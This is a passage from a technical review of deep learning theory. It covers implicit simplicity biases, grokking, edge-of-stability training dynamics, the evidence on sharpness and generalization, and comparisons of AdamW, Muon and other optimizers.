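a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

and the mode reaches half its final strength at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, a mode with s = 4 gets there at about 1.0 and one with s = 1 at about 3.5. A network with a single layer follows a different equation, and all its modes reach half strength at about 0.7.

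| Time | Two layers, s = 4 | Two layers, s = 1 | One layer, s = 4 | One layer, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 2.53 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 3.46 | 0.86 |
| 3.5 | 4.00 | 0.52 | 3.88 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 3.97 | 0.99 |

At time 2, the two-layer network has learned the strong mode and almost nothing of the weak one, so the product of its weight matrices is nearly rank one. If the weak mode is noise, stopping training then leaves it out. This separation depends on a small initial value a₀. With a₀ = 0.1, the network has already learned 22 percent of the weak mode when the strong one reaches half strength, compared with less than 1 percent for a₀ = 0.001. Simon and colleagues list other factors that strengthen this preference for low rank, including greater depth, noisier batches and a penalty on large weights.

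In simulations on one hierarchical dataset, networks with a tanh nonlinearity followed roughly the same curves, though Saxe and colleagues warned that the match probably depends on the problem.

Under these assumptions, the bias affects the order of learning but not the final function, because the data determine a single best linear map and a wide enough network eventually reaches it. Many sets of weights produce that map, and the starting point determines which one training reaches. In f(x) = abx, training with small steps keeps a² − b² constant, which is why the start at (2, 0.5) ended near (2.33, 1.29).

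The bias towards low rank does change the final function when the data don't fully determine it. Consider a 2 × 2 table with three known entries, all equal to 1, and a fourth that doesn't appear in the loss. A one-layer model started at zero leaves the fourth entry at 0, which minimizes the sum of squared entries. A two-layer linear network with a very small start fills in a value close to 1, because a table of four ones has rank one. Minimizing a norm can still explain this second result if the norm measures the weights in the two layers instead of the entries in the table. But Razin and Cohen proved in 2020 that for some other incomplete tables, training drives every norm to infinity while the table gets ever closer to low rank.

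### Functions that vary slowly

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, proposed frequency as the measure of simplicity. A low-frequency function changes gradually as its input changes, while a high-frequency one has many small fluctuations. They found that networks learn low frequencies faster, a tendency called spectral bias. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) quantifies this bias for very wide two-layer networks. With one-dimensional inputs, the time to learn a wave of frequency k grows as k², so a wave with ten times the frequency takes a hundred times as long to learn.

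Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved a more general version using the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. A very wide network learns separate patterns, each at a rate set by one eigenvalue of this kernel. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, smoother patterns have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster.

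The bias depends on the architecture, however. Two-layer networks without constant terms cannot represent waves of odd frequency, so they fail on some very smooth functions. Low frequency is also too crude a measure of a good classifier for real images, which has to be smooth near real examples but may change abruptly elsewhere. Fridovich-Keil (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found that changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 usually produced functions with higher frequencies overall, but lower frequencies close to the images of each class.

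### Short descriptions and large shares of parameter space

A function can also count as simple if a short program computes it. The length of the shortest such program is its Kolmogorov complexity, K. No algorithm can compute K in general, so researchers use the output of a compression method instead.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, linked a function's short description to its volume, the share of parameter space that produces it. Their network took seven binary inputs and gave one binary output, which allows 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They sampled up to 10 billion random parameter settings, without training the network, and counted how often each function appeared. A curve fitted to the counts suggests that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, and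 all the frequent functions were highly compressible. For instance, many parameter settings produce a constant function, because the output is constant whenever the last layer's constant term outweighs everything else.

This pattern agrees with a bound from algorithmic information theory, P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b), where P(f) is the probability of drawing function f and the constants a and b don't depend on f. The bound limits how common complex functions can be, but a simple function may still be rare, and the theory does not prove that networks favour simple functions. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves a bias towards a narrower kind of simplicity. It shows that random networks favour functions that give the same answer to most inputs, and that in the infinite-width limit this preference grows with the number of layers.

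In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened the bias toward simple functions to test whether it causes good generalization. They did this by giving networks with tanh units larger random starting weights, which makes complex functions more common. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the rest. Networks with a weaker bias did much worse on simple target functions, and all the networks did badly on very complex ones. A learner that picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions fitting the training data did no better than chance.

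The bias has to be strong because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and each level of complexity is about equally likely overall. With a slightly weaker bias of 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 100 would together be about a thousand times as likely as those of complexity zero. In the network with the weakest bias, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one, but this did not outweigh the larger number of complex functions.

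An intervention like this is better evidence than a correlation, and the results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern. But larger starting weights also make a network's output more sensitive to small changes in its input, so the experiment can't show whether the results were due to short descriptions or to smoothness.

### How much of the selection is volume?

If common functions generalize well, gradient descent may work simply because it tends to find them. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) supports this view. It compares how often SGD reaches each function with how often random sampling would, counting only parameter settings that fit the training data. The two frequencies correlate closely, which suggests that SGD is not the main source of the bias.

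Later experiments conflicted. In one study, networks found by random guessing generalized worse than trained ones, while another found that typical networks with low training loss often did as well as trained ones or better. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the first study used at most 32 training examples and the second used many more. To test sizes in between, they used networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. Random guessing would almost never fit 600 images, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. The amount of steering needed shows how common each combination is. For their basic network, these were the test accuracies of a typical perfect fit and of gradient descent (Fashion-MNIST has pictures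 of clothing in place of digits):

| Training images | MNIST, typical fit | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, typical fit | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the data grow. The gap in percentage points does shrink, but the ratio of errors rises on one dataset and falls on another. On MNIST, the typical fit makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. So volume explains much of the accuracy in these small networks, but training adds some accuracy that volume does not explain. Part of that may arise because gradient descent with a large learning rate cannot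 settle where the loss curves sharply.

Volume is also an incomplete explanation in principle, because whether a solution generalizes depends on the test data. Whether good solutions fill most of the space therefore depends partly on the data. Pakman and colleagues explain the large volume of good solutions as the result of a bias towards simple functions, combined with data that simple functions fit.

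### Parity, where the definitions conflict

For ordinary functions, different measures of simplicity mostly give the same ranking. In the refund example, "always agree" is simpler than "agree within thirty days" by any of these measures, so a bias towards simplicity could favour the wrong rule. This problem is known as shortcut learning.

Parity is a clear exception. A parity function checks whether an even or odd number of certain bits are 1. Its description is very short, but changing any one of those bits flips the answer, so its frequency is as high as possible on those bits. Parity is also hard to learn by gradient descent because, unlike in the deep linear network, there is no weaker pattern to learn first. If the label depends on 10 bits out of 20, there are 184,756 possible sets, and a rule that uses only nine of the right bits predicts no better than a coin flip.

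*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with plain fully connected networks on noisy parities. The transformers coped better with noise but did worse on parities over many bits. The fully connected networks improved steadily with more data. With a fixed number of training steps, giving the transformer more distinct examples could even lower its accuracy, because it learned more slowly. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different regularization, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture. Still, any measure of simplicity that predicts what networks learn will probably have to take the architecture into account.

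### Grokking as a test case

Power and colleagues discovered in 2022 that a network can fit its training data long before it begins to generalize, which they called grokking. They trained small transformers on half of the entries in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within a thousand steps, but accuracy on the remaining entries took close to a million steps to reach the same level. Grokking is useful for comparing theories of implicit bias because the same network passes through two very different solutions that both fit the data.

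Nanda and colleagues worked out the second solution in 2023. Their one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113 from 30 percent of the addition table. For a frequency k, it places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. A candidate answer c gets the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is correct. With only one frequency, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 and the right one scores 1, so the network adds the scores from a handful of frequencies to increase the difference.

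By tracking these frequencies during training, Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit formed gradually while test accuracy was still poor. Accuracy jumped only towards the end, as the network removed what it had memorized. In their setup this required weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. (Weight decay is an explicit preference for small weights, so this is not purely implicit bias.)

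One explanation, proposed by Varma and colleagues in 2023, is that memorizing requires a larger weight norm with every extra example, while the general circuit requires the same norm for any number of examples. Above some critical amount of data, weight decay therefore favours the general circuit. This led them to a new prediction, which they confirmed in experiments, that a network that has already generalized should go back to memorizing if it is trained further on too little data.

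But small weights don't fully explain grokking. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues produced it without weight decay in a two-layer network learning a polynomial. They proposed that the network first fits the data using its initial features and changes those features only later. *Is grokking a computational glass relaxation?* (2025) describes an optimizer that finds general solutions with large weights and without the delay. It also reports that general solutions occupy more of parameter space than memorizing ones, with no barrier of rare states between the two. This supports the volume account but leaves unexplained why ordinary training takes so long to reach the larger region.

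The general circuit also does better on two other measures. In 2025, DeMoss and colleagues compressed networks throughout training and found that their compressed size rose as they memorized and fell as they generalized. Without regularization, the compressed size stayed high. In 2023, Morwani and colleagues proved that maximizing a certain margin in a two-layer network with squared activations leads to circular features like the ones Nanda and colleagues found. But their maximum-margin solution uses every possible frequency, while the trained transformer used only a few.

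Low frequency does not help explain the circuit. The frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found were not especially low. There is no reason to expect them to be, because the network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols with no order, and multiplying every number by k modulo 113 preserves addition but turns a wave of frequency 1 into one of frequency k.

Grokking also shows that a preference for simplicity can mean either finding simple solutions early or ending with them. Deep linear networks learn the simple part of the solution first, but in modular addition the solution that is simpler by most measures comes last. A theory has to predict both how fast training finds each solution and which one it ends with.

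### What is missing

The solvable models each leave out something essential. Deep linear networks have realistic interactions between layers but can compute only linear functions of their inputs. Kernel models, which describe certain very wide networks, can learn nonlinear functions, but their output is linear in their parameters, as in linear regression, so they cannot learn new features. Simon and colleagues list finding a solvable model that is nonlinear in both its inputs and its parameters as an open problem.

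Recent work has solved special cases. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) analyses networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For a fixed pattern of active units, such a network is linear, so the paper treats it as a set of linear modules and calculates how each one learns. This leaves open which units will be active. Other papers from 2025 derive the training dynamics of two-layer networks with squared activations. In one, Kunin and colleagues treat training as a series of long plateaus, each ending when the network learns a new feature. For modular addition, they use the size of each frequency in the encoding of the numbers to predict the order in which the circular features appear. Simon and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Marchetti and colleagues on such features in other algebraic tasks, but conclude that no general framework has emerged.

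The second open problem is to find one measure of complexity that training can be shown to minimize among functions with low loss. Simon and colleagues name Kolmogorov complexity, circuit size and weight norm as candidates, and ask in which limits the minimization would be exact. Progress since 2025 has mostly been in measurement. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes a frequency-based measure because older ones need carefully controlled datasets. DeMoss and colleagues can track a network's compressed size during training, and Mingard and colleagues can predict fairly well how complex the functions found by SGD will be, at least for functions of seven binary inputs. None of this work proves that training minimizes any of these measures.

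A proof for one architecture and optimizer would be a real advance, even if the measure applied only to them. The measure would have to make correct predictions in cases where the current candidates disagree, including incomplete tables and parity.

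## How gradient descent moves through the loss landscape

The loss landscape is the surface whose height at each parameter setting is the loss. Classical theory gives little reason to expect gradient descent to do well on a neural network's landscape, because the loss is nonconvex. A convex loss is shaped like a single bowl, but a nonconvex loss can have many valleys, as well as flat points where the loss is high, such as a = b = 0 for the model f(x) = abx. For nonconvex losses, the standard theorems guarantee only that gradient descent approaches a point where the slope is zero. Even this guarantee requires a learning rate below a limit that depends on the curvature, and ordinary training exceeds that limit.

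### The stability threshold

The limit is easiest to derive for the loss L(x) = ½ax², where a is the curvature. The slope is ax, so one step of gradient descent gives

x ← x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa, where a is the curvature. The distance shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive a means a < 2/η. With η = 0.02, the threshold is a = 100. At a = 90 the factor is −0.8, so each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it, and after ten steps about 11 percent of the distance remains. At a = 110 the factor is −1.2, and after ten steps the distance is about six times its starting value. The loss (2θ − 6)² from the first example of gradient descent has curvature 8, so at η = 0.25 the factor was −1 and θ alternated forever.

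With many parameters, the curvature depends on the direction. The eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, give the main directions, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along them. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent moves along each of these directions independently, so one direction with curvature above 2/η is enough to make training diverge. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, S.

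For losses that are not quadratic, the textbook result is the descent lemma. If the sharpness never exceeds ℓ, then

new loss ≤ old loss − ½η(2 − ηℓ)‖∇L‖²

The lemma guarantees progress for any learning rate η below 2/ℓ, and the guaranteed progress is largest at η = 1/ℓ. The natural explanation for successful training would be that the sharpness stays below 2/η throughout.

### The edge of stability

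In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues measured the sharpness during training and found that it does not stay below 2/η. They computed each gradient on the full training set so random batches could not affect the result. Their main experiments used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and eleven networks, some fully connected and some convolutional, with several nonlinearities and two loss functions. They also trained a transformer on Wikipedia text, deep linear networks on random data, and three standard image classifiers on all of CIFAR-10.

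The pattern was similar everywhere. While the sharpness is below 2/η, it tends to keep rising, which Cohen and colleagues call progressive sharpening. Once it crosses 2/η, the parameters begin to oscillate along the sharpest direction with growing swings, as the quadratic calculation predicts. In one run with η = 0.01, the loss spiked about 215 steps after the crossing. On a quadratic loss, the swings would grow without limit, but in the networks the sharpness stopped rising and hovered at or just above 2/η. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

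They also tested whether the learning rate was holding the sharpness down. In one run, they waited until the sharpness had settled at 200 and then cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300. The sharpness started rising at once and stopped at the new threshold of 300. Momentum, which adds a share β of the previous step to the current one, raises the threshold to (2 + 2β)/η, and the sharpness settled there when they used it.

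A learning rate small enough to avoid this regime would be impractical. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG image classifier with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the threshold throughout would require a learning rate of less than 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at η = 0.16.

Nobody has a general explanation for progressive sharpening. It is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With the −ln p loss, sharpness usually drops near the end of training.

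### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why training at the edge of stability does not diverge. The quadratic calculation treats the curvature as fixed, but in a real network it changes as the parameters move. Let u be the sharpest direction and x the displacement along it from a reference point on the valley floor. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

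∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S

Here ∇L is the gradient at the reference point. The term xSu changes sign with x and produces the oscillation. The last term contains ∇S, the direction in which sharpness increases fastest, and it has the same sign on both sides of the valley. Because gradient descent moves against the gradient, every swing also pushes the parameters towards lower sharpness. Doubling the swing makes this push four times as strong.

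Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Two further numbers describe the landscape near the reference point: α = −∇L·∇S measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖² measures how strongly the oscillation lowers it. The approximate dynamics are

x ← −(1 + ηy)x

y ← y + η(α − βx²/2)

These equations produce a cycle with four stages:

1. While x is small, the sharpness rises by ηα per step.
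2. Once y is positive, x grows by a factor of 1 + ηy per step and changes sign each time.
3. When |x| exceeds √(2α/β), the push from the oscillation outweighs ordinary sharpening, and the sharpness falls.
4. When the sharpness drops below 2/η, y is negative, so the oscillation dies down and the cycle starts again.

For example, take η = 0.02, α = 50 and β = 10,000. The threshold is then 100, ordinary descent adds 1 to the sharpness per step, and the push takes over when |x| exceeds 0.1. Starting from a tiny displacement, the equations give these values:

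| Steps after reaching the threshold | Sharpness | Size of swing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.001 |
| 12 | 112 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 120 | 0.03 |
| 24 | 123 | 0.12 |
| 28 | 103 | 0.46 |
| 30 | 60 | 0.32 |
| 32 | 52 | 0.001 |

The sharpness rises slowly and then collapses within a few steps. The collapse is so deep here because the example sharpens unrealistically fast. When Damian and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the same learning rate, its sharpness took about 2,200 steps to reach 100 and then hovered around that value.

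They proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent stays close to the path of a procedure that minimizes the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The proof assumes that progressive sharpening occurs and that only one direction is unstable. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, instead constructed a simple function for which they could prove that training ends with the sharpness just below 2/η.

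### Central flows

In real networks, several directions are often unstable at once, and their oscillations interact chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid this difficulty by predicting only the average path. Over many steps x averages to zero, so the term xSu drops out, but x² has a positive average σ². The average path w(t) then follows the equation

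dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

They call this path the central flow. They find σ² from the fact that the sharpness stays constant at the edge of stability, which requires σ² = 2α/β. In the example, this gives σ² = 0.01, or a typical swing of 0.1. When several directions are unstable, a covariance matrix replaces σ², and a similar condition determines it. Below the threshold, σ² is zero and the path is the gradient flow, the path gradient descent would follow with infinitely small steps.

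Cohen, Damian and colleagues compared the central flow with real training runs on six architectures, including a transformer and a convolutional network. The weights predicted by the central flow generally stayed close to the actual weights, while those predicted by the gradient flow drifted far away. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the oscillations in each unstable direction. Its derivation is not rigorous, so the evidence for it comes from these experiments.

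The central flow also explains why the loss can keep rising and falling while training makes steady progress. The measured loss is approximately the loss on the valley floor plus σ²/η (0.5 in the example) from the oscillation. The loss never rises along the central flow. A larger learning rate moves the parameters faster but also confines them to flatter regions.

The predictions get worse at large learning rates, after large spikes, and in networks with ReLU units, whose slope changes abruptly. They are also less accurate with the −ln p loss than with squared error. The calculations take so much computation that the tests used only small networks, and the theory does not yet cover momentum or random batches.

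### Batch noise and flat solutions

In SGD, the random error in each gradient estimate shrinks as one over the square root of the batch size. With minibatches, the sharpness does not settle at a value researchers can calculate from the learning rate, but larger learning rates and smaller batches both lead to flatter regions. This matters for generalization if flatter solutions predict new data better, a claim researchers have disputed for years.

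Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, provided influential early evidence that they do. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and with batches containing 10 percent of the training data. Instead of the top eigenvalue, they measured roughly how much the loss could rise, in percent, within a small box around the solution. Four of the networks gave these results:

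| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |

Keskar and colleagues proposed that the noise in small batches knocks the parameters out of narrow valleys but not wide ones. They also expected flat solutions to generalize, because these solutions still work after their parameters are coarsely rounded and so have tighter compression bounds.

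But batch size also changes the number of updates. With 50,000 training images, one pass through the data gives 195 updates at a batch size of 256 and only 10 at 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) notes that small-batch training also takes the weights farther from their starting point. A survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), describes experiments in which the accuracy gap disappeared when researchers adjusted the number of updates. It also describes ImageNet training with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy, using a larger learning rate that increased gradually at the start. So large-batch training does not have to generalize worse, and the original correlation does not show that flatness was the cause.

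*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised a more basic objection. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant leaves the function unchanged but can make the sharpness arbitrarily large. The two-parameter network f(x) = abx has the same property. With the loss (2ab − 6)², the sharpness at any perfect fit is 8(a² + b²). This is 48 at (a, b) = (1.73, 1.73) and about 7,200 at (30, 0.1), yet both networks compute 3x and make the same predictions on new data. Sharpness in this sense therefore cannot determine how well a function generalizes.

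One fix is to change each weight in proportion to its size when measuring sharpness. In the two-parameter example, this adaptive sharpness is 144 for every perfect fit. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptive sharpness on image classifiers trained from scratch and on fine-tuned image and language models, and found that it did not correlate well with generalization. For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. Sharpness mostly correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, which could help or hurt generalization depending on the task. In several cases, the sharper models did better on data from a different source than the training data.

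Later work has further weakened the case for flatness as a general explanation. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found that the relationship between flatness and generalization varies even among two-layer ReLU networks. In one setting, flatness provably implies generalization. In another, some of the flattest solutions generalize badly, and algorithms that minimize sharpness fail too. In a third, some of the flattest solutions also generalize badly, but the algorithms still find ones that generalize well, so something other than flatness must explain their success. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, showed that a tighter boundary between two classes can increase sharpness even when a network generalizes perfectly. *Generalization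 at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reported that among GPT-2 language models trained with AdamW, sharper models tended to have smaller gaps between training and test loss.

Flatness may still help in some cases. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) tests this on grokking with sharpness-aware minimization, which steps using the gradient at a nearby point with higher loss. Flatness was not necessary for generalization and did not reliably produce it, but encouraging flatness made the switch from memorizing to generalizing much faster. This result is more informative than another correlation because the researchers directly changed how much training encouraged flatness. The paper also constructs a two-layer model in which a memorizing solution and a general one are equally flat, but the general one has smaller weights once there is enough data.

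### What Adam and Muon do to the gradient

The edge-of-stability results above mostly concern plain gradient descent, but language models need optimizers that change the gradient before taking a step. AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter w, where g is the current gradient for that parameter:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − ηm/(√v + ε) − ηλw

The average m smooths the gradient over recent steps, and √v measures its typical size. Dividing one by the other removes the gradient's scale. If one parameter has a steady gradient of 10 and another a steady gradient of 0.001, plain gradient descent moves the first 10,000 times as far, while AdamW moves both by about η. If a gradient keeps switching between +1 and −1, m stays near zero and the parameter hardly moves. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and the last term is weight decay. (AdamW also corrects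 both averages early in training, because they start at zero.)

Muon instead treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole. It first averages this gradient over recent steps, as m does. The singular value decomposition splits the average into directions of different strengths, as with the modes of a deep linear network. Muon keeps these directions but sets every singular value to approximately 1, so the update is about equally strong along each of them.

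Computing the decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon uses a Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. After scaling the matrix M down, it repeatedly replaces M with aM + bMMᵀM + c(MMᵀ)²M. This turns each singular value s into as + bs³ + cs⁵ and leaves the directions unchanged. For example, with a = 1.5, b = −0.5 and c = 0, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Muon uses different coefficients and repeats the step five times.

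A 2 × 2 example shows how AdamW and Muon differ. Suppose the gradient matrix has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) and stays the same from step to step. It has strength 4 along the direction (1, 1) and strength 2 along (1, −1). AdamW rescales all four entries to 1, so its update has no effect on an input along (1, −1). Muon's update has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which affects both directions equally. In language models, Muon updates most of the weight matrices but not the token embeddings or the output layer.

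### How much faster are the newer optimizers?

Researchers have often reported that new optimizers train language models up to twice as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that AdamW was poorly tuned in many of these comparisons. Raising the learning rate in one widely used recipe made AdamW about twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters.

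Their own comparison covered eleven optimizers, models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and one to eight times the standard 20 tokens per parameter. For the smaller models, they tuned each optimizer separately by changing one setting at a time until no change helped. They measured speedup by how much data AdamW would need to reach the same final loss, so a speedup of 1.4 means AdamW needs 1.4 times as many tokens.

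| Parameters | Best speedups over tuned AdamW |
|---|---|
| 130 million | up to 1.4 |
| 300 and 520 million | about 1.3 |
| 1.2 billion | about 1.1 |

The fastest optimizers on the smaller models were Muon, Soap and Kron, which all multiply the gradient by matrices instead of rescaling each entry. But at 1.2 billion parameters, Muon and Soap were no longer clearly faster than NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW. Muon's lower loss also did not improve the average score on ten benchmarks, which was 67.0 percent with Muon and 67.2 percent with AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues measure speedup in tokens rather than time. They cite evidence that good implementations of matrix methods can keep the extra computation below 10 percent per step, but an overhead near that limit would cancel most of a 1.1-fold speedup.

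A curve fitted to these runs predicts that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. The prediction extrapolates well beyond the largest model in the study, and Kimi K2, a much larger language model, was trained with a variant of Muon.

The ranking also depends on the amount of data. Muon was best at up to four times the standard amount, but Soap and Kron did better at eight times. Rankings can also change during training, because loss curves may cross as the learning rate falls towards the end.

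In a similar comparison, however, Semenov and colleagues (2025) found that Mars and AdEMAMix, two relatives of AdamW, beat Muon. Wen, Hall and colleagues think batch size explains most of the disagreement. The most carefully tuned experiments by Semenov and colleagues used batches of 20,000 or 100,000 tokens, while those by Wen, Hall and colleagues used at least 400,000. Mars and AdEMAMix average out noise in the gradient, which helps most with small batches. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also tuned their learning rates differently, so only an experiment that varied batch size alone would settle the question.

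### Why adaptive optimizers are fast

Researchers have long suspected that Adam adapts to the curvature of the loss, although it records squared gradients, not curvature. By studying RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, Cohen, Damian and colleagues found that it can do so through oscillation. At the edge of stability, the gradient along a sharp direction is mostly an oscillating term equal to the displacement in that direction multiplied by the curvature, so the squared gradient contains information about the curvature.

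The clearest case is a simplified RMSProp with one step size for all parameters. Its average step size settles at 2/S, the largest stable value when the sharpness is S. If the sharpness doubles, the oscillation increases the running average of squared gradients until the step size has halved. The learning rate setting then affects the step size indirectly, by controlling how strongly the oscillation pushes training towards flatter regions, where the optimizer can take larger steps. A higher setting therefore often slows progress at first and speeds it up later.

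Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested whether this push matters by removing it from the central flow while keeping the rule for choosing the step size. Training moved into sharper regions, took smaller steps and became slower. The same happened with full RMSProp, which has a separate step size for each parameter. This is good evidence that steering towards flatter regions makes these optimizers faster, at least in small networks trained without batch noise.

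They also tested how well RMSProp sets the step size for each parameter. At the same points in training, its step sizes usually, but not always, reduced the loss faster than plain gradient descent with the largest stable learning rate. A simpler rule, which maximizes the harmonic mean of the step sizes while keeping training stable, did better than RMSProp.

Another possible explanation is that Adam copes better with noisy gradients. If this were the main reason, Adam's advantage over SGD should shrink as larger batches reduce the noise. Cohen, Damian and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kunstner and colleagues that found the opposite.

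Wen, Hall and colleagues found that Muon, Soap and Kron get similar speedups on small models, though their rules are quite different. This suggests that treating the gradient as a matrix is what helps, but the comparison was not a controlled test of that explanation. The researchers conjecture that Soap and Kron outperform Muon with more data because, unlike Muon, they also track squared gradients.

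### What would count as understanding

A theory of optimization should predict which optimizer will win before anyone runs the comparison. Wen, Hall and colleagues can already predict good settings. Using formulas fitted to smaller models, they chose AdamW's settings for a model with 1.2 billion parameters and came within 0.003 of the best loss that a full search found. But they had to fit those formulas to many runs of each optimizer. A theory would have to explain why model size, batch size and the amount of data change the ranking, and then predict the winner for a combination nobody has tried. (Theory does help with one part of this, scaling the learning rate with a network's width.)

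A theory of gradient descent should also predict when training becomes unstable. For many networks trained on full batches, gradient descent follows the gradient flow until the sharpness reaches 2/η, so researchers can use the flow to predict when oscillation will begin. However, computing the flow is slower than training the network. To predict instability without computing the flow, a theory would have to derive the rise in sharpness from the architecture and the data. It would also have to distinguish harmless oscillation from failure, because real training sometimes diverges at very large learning rates while the central flow never does. Without such a theory, engineers need precautions such as the K2 Team's frequent saves.

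The hardest thing to predict is how the choice of optimizer changes the learned solution. In the two-parameter network, theory can predict this for the weights. With very small steps, a start at (2, 0.5) leads to a fit with sharpness 57. With η = 0.04 the sharpness threshold is 50, so gradient descent cannot settle there and must move to a more balanced pair of weights. Both pairs compute 3x, so the step size makes no difference to the output.

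The choice of optimizer might affect how a large network responds to particular inputs. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that training loss and validation loss followed the same trend for all the optimizers they tested, so none had an advantage on new data from the same source. But two customer-support models trained with different optimizers could have the same average loss and still treat a refund request made 45 days after purchase differently. To predict this, a theory would have to identify, before training, the inputs on which the two models will give different answers.

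## What very wide networks show about feature learning and training settings

A network's width is the number of neurons in each hidden layer. Theorists often let the width go to infinity, because the behaviour of single neurons then averages out and only their overall distribution matters. Simon and colleagues compare this to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which also describes real gases well.

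The infinite-width limit depends on how the network is scaled. A wider layer sums more terms, so a scaling factor must shrink as width grows to keep the sum from growing without bound. How fast that factor shrinks determines whether the network learns any features.

### Two output scales

Consider a two-layer network with n hidden neurons,

f(x) = s · Σ aᵢφ(wᵢ·x)

where φ is a nonlinearity, the starting weights are random numbers of size about 1, and s is a fixed output scale. The two standard choices for s are 1/√n and 1/n.

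Suppose training has to change the output by about 1. All n neurons can move the output in the same direction, so their effects add up. With s = 1/√n, each neuron needs to change by only about 1/√n, which is 0.01 in a layer of 10,000 neurons. With s = 1/n, each neuron has to change by about 1, however wide the layer is.

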